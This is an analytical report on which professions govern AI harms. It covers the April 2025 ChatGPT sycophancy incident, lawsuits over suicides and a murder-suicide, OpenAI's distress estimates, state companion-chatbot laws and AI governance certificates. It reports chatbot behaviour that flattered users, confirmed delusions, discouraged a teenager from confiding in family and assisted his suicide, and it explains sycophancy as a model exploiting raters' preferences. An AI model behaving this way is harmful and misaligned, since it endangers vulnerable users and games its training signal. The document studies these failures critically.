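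Along with the delay, the company moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to projects that included alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Measured by staff and budget, alignment had clearly gained jurisdiction. The newcomers know how the company trains its models, which should help. But the move also leaves much of the work to engineers who have spent their careers making models more capable, and they may return to that once training resumes. Superalignment's experience suggests that staff and computing resources are better measured a year after the announcement than on the day it is made.

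Specialists' influence on the delay is hard to judge. Amodei writes that "we" decided, without saying who proposed it or whether anyone objected. Alignment staff had been making the case in public. In September Anthropic's alignment lead, quoting an earlier essay by Amodei, wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Because the specialists and the chief executive agreed, the delay doesn't show whose view would have prevailed if they had disagreed.

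*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes disagreements inside the two companies. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Axios that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to its delay.

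The sources are anonymous, and the article does not say how many of them work on safety or what share of employees agree with them. Fortune (2026) reports that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic gave a somewhat different picture in September, saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The researcher thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If that is right, the executives may understand the danger and still feel unable to stop. Either way, employees who talk to reporters, sign petitions or resign are using the methods of people who cannot halt a training run themselves.

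Even a veto over public releases would now cover only part of the risk. In August Anthropic disclosed that its employees were heavily using an unreleased system, "Model 2", for coding and other work, and that it had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Some employees at both companies favour keeping future models internal permanently. Usage policies and account bans are designed for customers, and launch reviews don't apply to models that are never launched. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that its responsibility "starts in training". To oversee internal models, safety staff would need a say in which models the company trains and what its own researchers may do with them, the decisions executives have been least willing to share.

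## Chatbot users in mental distress: a harm claimed by several groups

More than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, according to an estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). Other users have become dependent on the chatbot, or have come to believe, with its encouragement, that they were talking to spirits or living in a simulation. Staff in trust and safety, responsible AI and alignment all know something about this kind of harm, and clinicians know more about the people who suffer it. Yet in the spring of 2025 OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of distress or testing new versions of ChatGPT for excessive agreement with users.

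### Why no group's methods fit

Trust and safety departments have long had rules about self-harm. On a social network, a moderator can remove a post that encourages suicide or send its author a crisis line number. These methods suit user posts, which a reviewer can judge one at a time. In a chatbot conversation, each reply can look acceptable while the whole exchange leads someone deeper into despair.

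Alignment researchers study *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model exploits quirks in the people who judge its replies instead of giving better replies. Fine-tuning can easily cause this because people often prefer agreement. For an alignment researcher, a chatbot that praises a bad business plan has the same defect as one that confirms a delusion. This view is reduction in Nnona's sense, and it leaves out whatever makes the deluded user more vulnerable.

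Responsible AI staff would ask who is most at risk, such as teenagers or people with a history of psychosis. But they usually work by comparing groups, which is hard when a company seldom knows a user's psychiatric history. Clinicians are the only group claiming this harm who are licensed, and they can tell ordinary sadness from an emergency. But they are used to patients they can examine and see again, so their experience doesn't prepare them well to write one rule for hundreds of millions of strangers.

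### Warnings from 2020

OpenAI employees noticed the risk to users in mental distress two years before ChatGPT existed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, was using OpenAI's language model. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicide, and it sometimes gave disturbingly detailed guidance. Some of her colleagues argued that adults should be free to use an app like Replika.

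OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. This was a typical trust and safety remedy, which treated the harm as a customer's misuse. The ban did not cover emotional dependence, and once OpenAI was selling its own chatbot, there was no outside developer to ban for harm that chatbot caused.

In 2024 a group of OpenAI's safety researchers joined a team at the MIT Media Lab to study people's emotional engagement with ChatGPT, which they call "affective use". They surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused those outcomes, because lonely or troubled people may use it more. But the finding should have worried OpenAI, which measured success partly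 by how often people came back. The researchers had noticed and measured a risk, but they did not decide what OpenAI released.

### The April 2025 update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users got by default. Users soon complained that the updated model flattered them absurdly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

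The fault came from training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial when tested separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Several groups examined the update before its release. Automated tests of maths, coding and personality mostly gave good results. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. A small trial with real users also went well, and four employees told the *Times* that participants were more likely to return each day. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought the new version felt wrong. OpenAI released the update because it gave the good results more weight than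 what it later called "subjective flags".

The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the *Times* that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem but never reported it as a formal test result. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had released a model whose goals were clearly different from the ones the company wanted.

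OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of that process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so the method was available. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add a sycophancy test to the process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was hard to quantify.

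Restoring an earlier version did not solve the problem. That version dated from March, and Altman admitted that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at maths, science and coding than the one before it.

### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and killed himself in April. These conversations began weeks before the update that OpenAI later withdrew, so the update cannot explain most of what happened. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and eventually gave him practical help with suicide. A check that looked only for a crisis line number would have passed some of these replies. After his parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards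 could "degrade" in long conversations.

Other families also sued. The Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, coordinated a first group of cases, including Raine. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion that discusses eight of them. Five of the eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, only two of them minors. Another of the coordinated suits concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, murdered her before killing himself. A rule about self-harm would not cover a victim like Adams, who never used the chatbot. The suit alleges that ChatGPT had convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose", according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

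The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated suits by December 2026. The families mostly allege negligence and a defective product. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would shield it from the stricter rules of product liability. This dispute affects who inside a company has to answer for the harm. If ChatGPT is a product, a court can examine its design, including the rewards used in training, which are the work of researchers and product managers. If it is a service, the families would have to rely more on showing that the company was careless.

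Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the main charge is deception, because OpenAI allegedly called harmful products safe. The complaints cover suicide, delusions, children's data and rogue agents. They also cite a promise of computing power for safety research that was not kept, apparently the one OpenAI made to Superalignment. Lawyers are therefore using a broken promise to alignment researchers as evidence about harm to consumers. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

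### Counting people in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users showed signs of distress in a given week. The company wrote detailed definitions of such conversations, had outside clinicians review them, and searched for matching messages. It also compared an updated GPT-5 with earlier models. The numbers of people below assume ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, the figure the *Times* gave.

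| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Replies meeting OpenAI's standard, before and after the update | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% to 97% | 42% |

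The numbers of people are less certain than they look. OpenAI warns that its search has to tolerate false alarms to find enough of the real cases, and when a condition is rare, even a few false alarms can inflate the estimate. In a group of 10,000 users, 0.07 per cent is seven people. A search that wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand would add about ten, more than doubling the estimate. Some people are also counted in more than one row.

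The estimates do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed, since many of those users would have been ill or suicidal anyway. The announcement also gives no comparable figure for the spring, so it cannot show whether the sycophantic versions made things worse. Some mental health professionals told the *Times* that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15 per cent of people are prone to delusional thinking.

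The automated tests probably overstate the progress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which lowered the initial scores. The clinicians' ratings suggest smaller gains, although they compare GPT-5 with a different model. In an independent evaluation, psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems and giving specific advice, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI says its latest models stayed more than 95 per cent reliable in such conversations on its own test.

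### Clinicians as advisers

After the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI sought help from many clinicians. In September 2025 it said that more than 90 physicians in 30 countries would advise it on mental health and help evaluate its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). By late October it described a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, more than 170 of whom had contributed to the recent work. They wrote ideal answers, rated the models' replies and advised on its approach. OpenAI also formed a council of outside experts on mental health and human-computer interaction.

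Clinicians thereby gained influence over what counts as a good reply, but OpenAI's descriptions of their work do not mention any power to stop a release. In Abbott's terms, their role is mainly advisory, with some intellectual jurisdiction because their judgements become training data and test scores. Their position is much weaker than that of NHS England's Clinical Safety Officers.

Expertise does not settle every case either. When clinicians rated the same replies as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time. This is only moderate agreement, since they would agree half the time by chance if each rated half the replies desirable. A company can reasonably treat these ratings as one source of evidence among several, but the disagreement also gives it more freedom to choose the standard.

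In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* presented a public test developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. The company wrote that most earlier tests had concentrated on emergencies and neglected everyday situations, such as difficult relationships and stress. This matters because users can become dependent on a chatbot through conversations that no crisis filter would flag. Because the test is public, outsiders can use it to compare companies' models, though a good score depends on the conversations its designers chose.

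That May, OpenAI had also introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature that connects people at risk of suicide with someone they know. The idea is sound, since suicide prevention experts stress the importance of human contact. But NPR reports that someone in crisis may have trouble setting it up. The people most likely to benefit may therefore need to turn it on before a crisis.

### Whether distress can delay a release

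OpenAI's framework for catastrophic risk did not cover users' mental distress. When the company described the April update, it gave cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples of the risks the framework covers. The areas OpenAI assigned to research leaders in 2026 do not include distress either. A chatbot that slowly worsens a user's delusions would therefore reach none of the framework's thresholds, even if it did so to thousands of people.

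Ordinary launch testing had to cover the harm instead. OpenAI already had baseline tests for suicide and self-harm, and in October 2025 it added tests for emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies for future models. This was progress, because a specialist could now cite a number when objecting to a launch. However, OpenAI didn't name a release it had delayed for this reason in either its May promise to block launches or its October announcement. By contrast, possible cyber risks delayed Astra in 2026.

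Anthropic brings the relevant skills closer together by letting Safeguards staff who find a harmful pattern ask for a change in Claude's training. The company also had a test that could measure sycophancy in 2022, well before OpenAI's failure. But having the test does not show that Claude's users were harmed less, and the strictest thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy do not cover distress.

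At Google, the team that studies chatbots' psychological effects also tests for weapons risks, so specialists in catastrophic harm are less likely to overlook users' mental health. But since Google moved the team out of its AI laboratory in 2026, the team has had to rely on another division to retrain a model. Harm that builds up through ordinary conversation is also hard to fit into Google's Frontier Safety Framework.

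### Three explanations for the delay

The evidence for a gap between occupations is strongest for the period before May 2025. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence and child abuse material, which are familiar trust and safety subjects. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but outside the launch process. The Model Behavior team noticed the flattery but had no test to support its judgement. Nobody had the job of studying how lonely users, agreeable replies and long conversations were connected.

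OpenAI has suggested that this use was new, writing in May 2025 that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. That is plausible, and the scale was certainly new. Delusions that grew over weeks of conversation may also have surprised people who had been thinking mostly about suicide and companionship. But people debating Replika had raised concerns about emotional dependence five years earlier, and an AI researcher had written about "sycophant models" in 2021. Krueger told the *Times* that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Novelty may explain why OpenAI underestimated the number of people affected, but it does not explain why the company had no test for sycophancy.

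Commercial pressure explains the decision to release the April update better than either of these. Executives had heard a warning but gave more weight to evidence that users liked the model and came back to it. In October 2025, after OpenAI had studied users in distress, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. That month Altman said ChatGPT could become friendlier again because the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems.

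There is some evidence against a purely commercial account. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model, at the risk of annoying users attached to the old one. It also withdrew the April update within days, although angry customers gave it a business reason to do so. And it kept the March version partly for its technical abilities as well as because people used it more.

The gap between groups probably made it easier for commercial pressure to prevail. OpenAI tried out on users only those candidate updates that had done well in tests of intelligence and safety. If those tests had covered sycophancy, the April version might have failed before anyone saw how popular it was. But a clear owner for the problem would also have needed the authority to reject a popular model, since OpenAI went back to a model it knew was too agreeable.

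### Laws on companion chatbots

American states have begun to require some of this work by law. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that 12 states had passed by September 2026. All of them require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI, detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer the user to help. Several also cover violence to others, eating disorders or severe emotional crises. These requirements are close to trust and safety's existing procedures, so that department is the obvious one to carry them out.

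Oregon comes closest to giving clinicians a legal role. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis information, the company must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how its chatbot should intervene further. Hawaii requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts. Many states also protect clinicians' established authority over therapy by restricting chatbots that present themselves as therapists. Connecticut instead forbids offering minors a companion chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions. A crisis message alone can hardly meet that standard, so a company will need people who can test and change the model.

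California has gone further towards controlling releases. Its first companion chatbot law took effect in January 2026 and mainly required disclosures and a protocol for suicide and self-harm. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second, Adam's Law, on 10 September with a set of other child-safety bills. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that from July 2027, companies that let children use these chatbots must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed one. The assessment must cover severe psychological harm, physical harm, privacy and unlawful discrimination, so it combines subjects that companies have often given to different teams. The companies must also have independent audits.

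The duty to assess risks before release lets safety staff tell a product manager that launching without an assessment would be illegal, an argument the Model Behavior team lacked in April 2025. But the assessment does not give them the power to stop a launch. The company has to describe the risks and what it has done about them, and, as with the Digital Services Act, it may be easier to check the document than the result. The definition of a companion chatbot probably includes some general-purpose products, so the largest developers cannot safely assume that the law covers only apps like Replika.

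New York followed in October with a law that bans 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm. LaCasse points out in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, which leaves companies little time to prepare. Like most of California's new duties, these bans protect children, but three of the five people whose deaths were described in the early coordinated cases were adults. For adults, the state laws mostly require disclosure and a response to a crisis, and let companies decide how agreeable a chatbot may be before a crisis begins.

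## Certificates, standards and training programmes

Oregon can require chatbot companies to use clinical expertise because degrees and licences show who has it. But nobody needs a licence to moderate content, test an AI system for bias or train a model to behave well. Associations and researchers have tried to make competence in these jobs easier to recognise through courses, exams, standards and codes of practice. Privacy professionals, who work in a neighbouring occupation, have used a certificate to help them move into AI work.

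### What a credential does

A group can reserve certain work for people with a particular credential, which limits competition and supports the group's pay. Sociologists, following Max Weber, call this *closure*. It is complete only when the law forbids everyone else to do the work, as it does with surgery.

Even when a job requires no licence, a credential can help an employer choose between applicants. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model, a qualification is good evidence of ability only if less able people find it harder to earn, so employers can't learn much about ability from one that almost anyone can get with a little time and money.

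Credentials also help outsiders who cannot judge the work. A legislator or an insurer may know little about psychology but can write "licensed psychologist" into a rule. The psychologists in Nnona's history could hardly have won legal recognition if nobody could tell who was a psychologist.

An association has to balance these uses. If it wants its certificate to spread quickly, it will make the certificate easy to get, but then it excludes hardly anyone.

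### An association for trust and safety

The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) began with a 2018 conference on content moderation convened by the law professor Eric Goldman. According to TSPA's *About Us*, the event showed that people in the field needed more of a community. Several companies funded the association's launch in 2020, each committing money for three years, according to its *Founding Supporters*. TSPA says its conference, TrustCon, drew more than 1,350 people from nearly 450 companies in 2026. Attendance equalled a little over 1 per cent of the workforce as TSPA estimates it.

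TSPA also publishes a free curriculum written by practitioners. Its first chapters covered making and enforcing policy, and transparency reporting. Before the curriculum, practitioners passed on what they knew mostly through mentoring or over coffee, according to TSPA's *Introducing the Trust and Safety Curriculum*. Writing it down gives moderators some of the portable knowledge that Abbott's railway dispatchers lacked.

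The Trust & Safety Teaching Consortium, a coalition of academics, companies and nonprofits, offers 13 slide decks with readings and exercises in *Teaching Trust and Safety*. A Stanford centre publishes the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* and planned its fifth annual research conference for October 2026.

None of this controls who may do the work. TSPA admits practitioners, students, people between jobs and academics in related fields, and sets no exam. Shulruff and Menking write that trust and safety is arguably not yet a profession because it requires no formal education, training or licence, though the association and the university courses have made this less clear. Of the 27 people who told them what they had studied, eight named political science, six social work or psychology, five computer science and four law.

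Abbott's definition leads to a similar conclusion. Trust and safety increasingly has the abstract knowledge of a profession, and a journal to develop it, but its practitioners are not an exclusive group because a company can give the work to anyone.

TSPA is also in a weak position to change this because it depends on employers' fees. Companies pay for their staff's membership, and TSPA sets each company's fee partly by its market value and partly by how many trust and safety staff it has. This makes joining cheap for workers. But a company that dismisses half its team will presumably pay less, and TSPA would find it awkward to campaign against the companies that fund it.

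### A standard for companies

In June 2025 the field gained an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — The safe framework* (2025). The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership wrote it, and the international standards bodies adopted it through a procedure for existing specifications. The Partnership calls itself a multi-stakeholder initiative, but only companies that operate digital services can be full members, according to *Applying the DTSP Safe Framework to Hosting, Registries, and Registrars* (2026), an account of a webinar by the internet industry association eco.

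The standard sets out commitments in five areas: product development, governance, enforcement, improvement and transparency. It suggests practices for each but lets companies use others, because a dating app and a web host face different kinds of abuse. It also explains how to assess a company's practices at three levels of depth, with more thorough assessments for large services and those that could do more harm.

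The Partnership presents the standard as guidance for a company's internal use, not as a certification scheme. It makes no recommendations on reporting the results to the public, so a company can assess itself and find serious gaps without disclosing them. The standard also applies to organisations, so following it does not qualify any individual for a job.

Trust and safety staff can still use the standard. The webinar's speakers suggested citing it when asking senior managers for money, and using it to document reasonable procedures and resist demands to cut off legitimate users. A request for more reviewers is harder to dismiss as one team's opinion if an international standard supports it. Regulators and large customers also often refer to international standards, and the Partnership is exploring how to attach trust and safety practices to existing certification schemes. If it succeeds,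 companies may need a certificate to win some contracts, and would need staff to help them get it.

### The case for a code of practice

Evans (2025) proposes going much further in *Advancing Trust & Safety*, a report for the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online. Evans, a lawyer who has worked at TikTok, starts from a conflict of interest among trust and safety staff, whose job is to protect users but who must also serve the company as employees. Some own shares, so they gain when the company grows.

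Evans would resolve the conflict with a professional code that puts society and users first, even against the employer's interests. Someone told to approve an unsafe feature could then cite the code and refuse. Staff would have authority to change, delay, halt or withdraw products and AI systems. Their leaders would report directly to the chief executive, and companies would have to keep written records of safety advice they rejected. Their incentive schemes would be worth as much as other employees' but would not depend on profit or growth.

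Evans argues that the code would work best if breaking it had consequences, up to losing the right to practise. But no professional body controls who can work in trust and safety, so the proposal also needs entry requirements. Evans notes that existing courses are optional, unstandardised and mostly available in the United States. The field has not agreed how long new moderators should work under supervision before making decisions alone.

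Evans compares the proposed code to those of accountants, who also face conflicts of interest because the companies they audit pay them. Such codes depend heavily on the law. An auditor's refusal to sign matters because many companies are legally required to have their accounts audited, but if a trust and safety manager refuses to approve a chatbot, the company can ask somebody else. Evans recognises this and wants legislators to protect the staff's independence and make companies notify regulators of job cuts that could affect safety.

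A government that licensed moderators could threaten to withdraw the licences of those who left its opponents' posts online, a danger that is smaller for accountants. A self-governing body would reduce the danger, but it would need funding from somewhere other than the platforms, and Evans asks the existing associations to consider whether their funding limits their freedom. Entry requirements could also exclude people who know a region or language well but lack a suitable degree. The parts of the proposal that avoid these problems, such as written records of rejected advice, are probably the best place to start. Such records would have settled what OpenAI's testers told managers about sycophancy in April 2025.

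### How privacy professionals entered AI governance

Many companies that use AI rather than develop it call their rules and reviews for it "AI governance". Much of this is responsible AI work under another name. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) has become the main association claiming this work, although privacy is not one of the three occupations that have argued for years over AI harms.

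Privacy teams were well placed to expand into AI governance because they already had staff, legal duties and a routine for assessing risky projects. According to IAPP, AI governance ranked ninth on average among privacy functions' strategic priorities in 2022 and second in 2023. A third of respondents to the 2023 survey complained of a lack of training and certification. The association held the first exam for its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate in April 2024.

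In *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, an opinion piece for IAPP, Troester-Falk makes the privacy profession's case. She argues that privacy staff were checking why organisations collect data, whether a new use is fair and who might suffer from it long before anyone called this AI governance. Her argument, a reduction in Nnona's sense, treats AI as a new setting for established work.

A privacy team's existing methods work well for some AI problems. If a customer asks a company to delete personal data, the team knows how to find it in ordinary databases. The team then has to learn whether the data helped to train a model and, if so, what deletion means. But a model can demean an ethnic group without revealing anything about an identifiable person, and a privacy assessment is less suited to finding that problem.

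Troester-Falk claims only part of the work for privacy staff. They would require a bias test, but data scientists would choose the method and run the test, and security teams would handle adversarial attacks on models. This is close to what Abbott called intellectual jurisdiction, with privacy staff defining what others must do. She also warns that privacy teams often absorb technical work because nobody else has claimed it, and that this can weaken them over time.

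The AIGP certificate suits people who write requirements. The exam has 100 questions, 85 of them scored, and candidates have two hours and 45 minutes including a break, according to Training Camp's *What Is AIGP*. The questions are multiple-choice, about 30 per cent of them based on scenarios, and cover the foundations of AI governance, laws and frameworks, and how to govern the development and use of AI. Candidates need no previous qualification. Tech Jacks Solutions' *IAPP AIGP Certification* lists the fee as $799.

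Passing shows that someone knows the main rules and concepts, but a multiple-choice exam can hardly show that they can test a model for bias. That matters because the work can include such testing, as Ashley Casovan, who runs IAPP's AI Governance Center, explains in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*

It is unclear how many people hold the certificate. Tech Jacks Solutions estimates about 4,000 worldwide, while Glacis, another vendor, reports more than 4,000 sign-ups in the first month. One of them may have confused applicants with holders. The number of holders is weak evidence of the certificate's influence unless employers ask for it.

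### Which departments hold the work

IAPP's surveys show that privacy staff have taken on a lot of AI governance, but the questions differ too much from survey to survey to show a steady rise.

| Survey | What it measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Privacy functions that had gained AI governance work | 57% |
| Spring 2024 | Privacy functions that had gained AI governance work | 59% |
| 2025–26 salary and jobs report | Privacy professionals who had taken on AI governance | 68% |
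| Research reported in 2026 | Companies where privacy has the main responsibility for it | 67% |

Only the figures for 2023 and 2024 measure the same thing, and they barely differ. Casovan also admits to "a little bias", because the association surveys privacy professionals. The bias may be larger than that, since a company where the security team or the engineers run AI governance is less likely to have a privacy officer answering questions about it.

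IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, written with the software company Credo AI, draws on a survey of more than 670 respondents in 45 countries and territories. It found that half of AI governance professionals typically work in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams, and found no clear best practice for where to place them.

Trust and safety hardly features in these companies. A later IAPP survey found that 81 per cent of organisations included privacy in their governance frameworks and 68 per cent included AI governance, but only 17 per cent included online safety, according to Captain Compliance's *IAPP's 2025 Organizational Digital Governance Report*. Privacy has an advantage because almost every large company holds personal data and can use a privacy specialist, while a bank or a manufacturer usually has no social network to moderate. Once these companies offer chatbots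 to their customers, they may well ask the privacy team to deal with abuse too.

The job postings in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* show what employers wanted before the AIGP existed. The paper's lead researcher read all the postings and sorted the qualifications into education, experience and interdisciplinary background. There was no category for certificates, so employers probably seldom asked for them. The job also had little official recognition. When the researchers searched the US government's list of 923 occupations for words such as "ethics" and "machine learning", they found only loosely related jobs, such as database architect.

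### Auditors and management systems

According to the same study, the arrival of AI auditors made formal training and certification more urgent. An auditor's report is useful only if outsiders trust the auditor, so auditing depends on credentials more than advising does. Casovan says companies are already asking accountants and internal auditors to review AI systems, which raises questions about how to train these reviewers.

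ISACA, an association for information systems auditors and security specialists, has responded by building on its existing qualifications. Holders of its certificate in AI security management must keep a security certificate active and complete ten hours of AI education a year, according to InfosecTrain's *ISACA AAISM vs. IAPP AIGP*. Its certificate in AI auditing is aimed at people who are already qualified auditors. These rules make the certificates better evidence of experience than one with no prerequisites. They also favour established occupations, because an AI ethics researcher who had tested models for bias for ten years would first need a qualification in security or auditing.

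Any AI certificate can quickly go out of date. IAPP introduced a new version of the AIGP syllabus in February 2026, less than two years after the first exam. Shepherd (2026) reports in *Inside ISACA’s race to help its members stay current* that it was clear at ISACA's European conference that year that security and governance staff had to move faster than ever to keep up.

Organisations can also get certificates from independent firms showing that they meet ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and risk assessments with which an organisation controls its use of AI. A certificate gives customers more assurance than a company's own promises, but it does not establish that a particular model is safe. The standard creates work for auditors and for people who keep good records,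 as the Digital Services Act has done in trust and safety.

### Fellowships and papers in alignment

Alignment researchers have little use for an exam. Their employers mostly hire people to do research and can read an applicant's papers and code, which are better evidence of research ability than multiple-choice answers. It would also be hard to keep a syllabus up to date with the methods. Newcomers instead compete for fellowships, in which they do a project with an established researcher and, if it goes well, leave with a paper and a reference.

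Admission to MATS, the best-known programme, became much harder unless places increased as fast as applications. By Spence's reasoning, harder admission would make a place better evidence of ability. It is less clear how much the training itself adds. A high placement rate alone would not show this, because people selected from a very large pool would often have found research jobs anyway. A fairer test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

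Referrals have a similar advantage, since a researcher who has worked with someone for months knows far more about that person than any examiner could. But their drawback is greater, because people outside the community have nobody to recommend them, and those inside have a reason not to offend the few researchers whose opinion counts. An anonymous exam has its faults, but it does not depend on who the candidate knows.

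If papers serve as credentials, it matters how well people check them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that alignment needs stricter standards of evidence than most AI research. A typical AI paper shows that a system can do something and reports its average performance, while an alignment paper often has to show that a system will not do something even when someone tries to make it. In alignment, a rare failure may matter more than thousands of successes.

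Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five good practices. Nine discussed the remaining risks or uncertainty in their results, and four reported worst cases or deliberate attacks. Only one met the test for transparency, and only one met the test for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim.

The result for independent checks is suggestive but weaker than it looks. Navaie judged all ten papers alone, though a larger study with a second judge is under way. Also, a new paper can rarely cite a replication of its own findings, because other researchers usually need to read it before repeating the work. Looking for later studies that tested each claim would better measure how often checking happens.

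The proposed remedy is a code with eight principles and a three-level scale for scoring papers against them. It also has four levels of disclosure for research that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish in full. In a trial on eight papers, the scores were fairly consistent, with an agreement statistic of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The code is meant to make safety claims easier for outsiders to inspect and challenge. It would not certify researchers or declare any system safe.

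Navaie recognises that a laboratory adopting the code alone could put itself at a disadvantage, because it would spend time documenting its weaknesses while competitors published faster. Journals and funders could solve this by applying the code to everyone. That might also make alignment papers more useful to employers and governments, which now have to rely heavily on the reputation of the researchers or their laboratory. But if the extra paperwork slowed research greatly, the people most worried about the pace of AI development would have good reason to object.

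### Social workers without a place on the team

Social workers have recognised credentials but little say over AI, while alignment researchers have the opposite problem. The United States had 221,791 licensed clinical social workers in 2020, more than any other group of licensed behavioural health specialists. Yoo and colleagues argue that social workers should hold decision-making positions in technology companies, human service organisations and policy institutions.

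Yoo and colleagues mainly recommend product management as a role for social workers. They support this by comparing the job's tasks with the nine competencies in the US accreditation standards for social work education. For example, social workers already assess clients in the surroundings where their problems occur, much as designers learn to watch and interview people doing real work. In one review the paper cites, clinicians took part in 17 of 24 studies of digital mental health tools, but Yoo and colleagues conclude that developers of these tools generally consult clinical experts without letting them make decisions.

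It is sensible for social workers to aim for product management, since product managers gained power when Microsoft and Meta broke up their ethics teams. Yoo and colleagues also warn that jobs in AI governance are not "stable career territory". But a social work licence gives no special claim to product management jobs, which require no licence. Social workers would compete with engineers and business graduates, and the similarity between the two jobs' methods may not persuade an employer who wants someone who has launched software before.

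### Law, employers and job security

None of the laws described so far requires someone in trust and safety, responsible AI or alignment to hold one of these certificates. NHS England does require Clinical Safety Officers to hold a professional registration, but as clinicians. According to Training Camp, the US Defense Department had not added the AIGP to its list of approved qualifications for cyber jobs.

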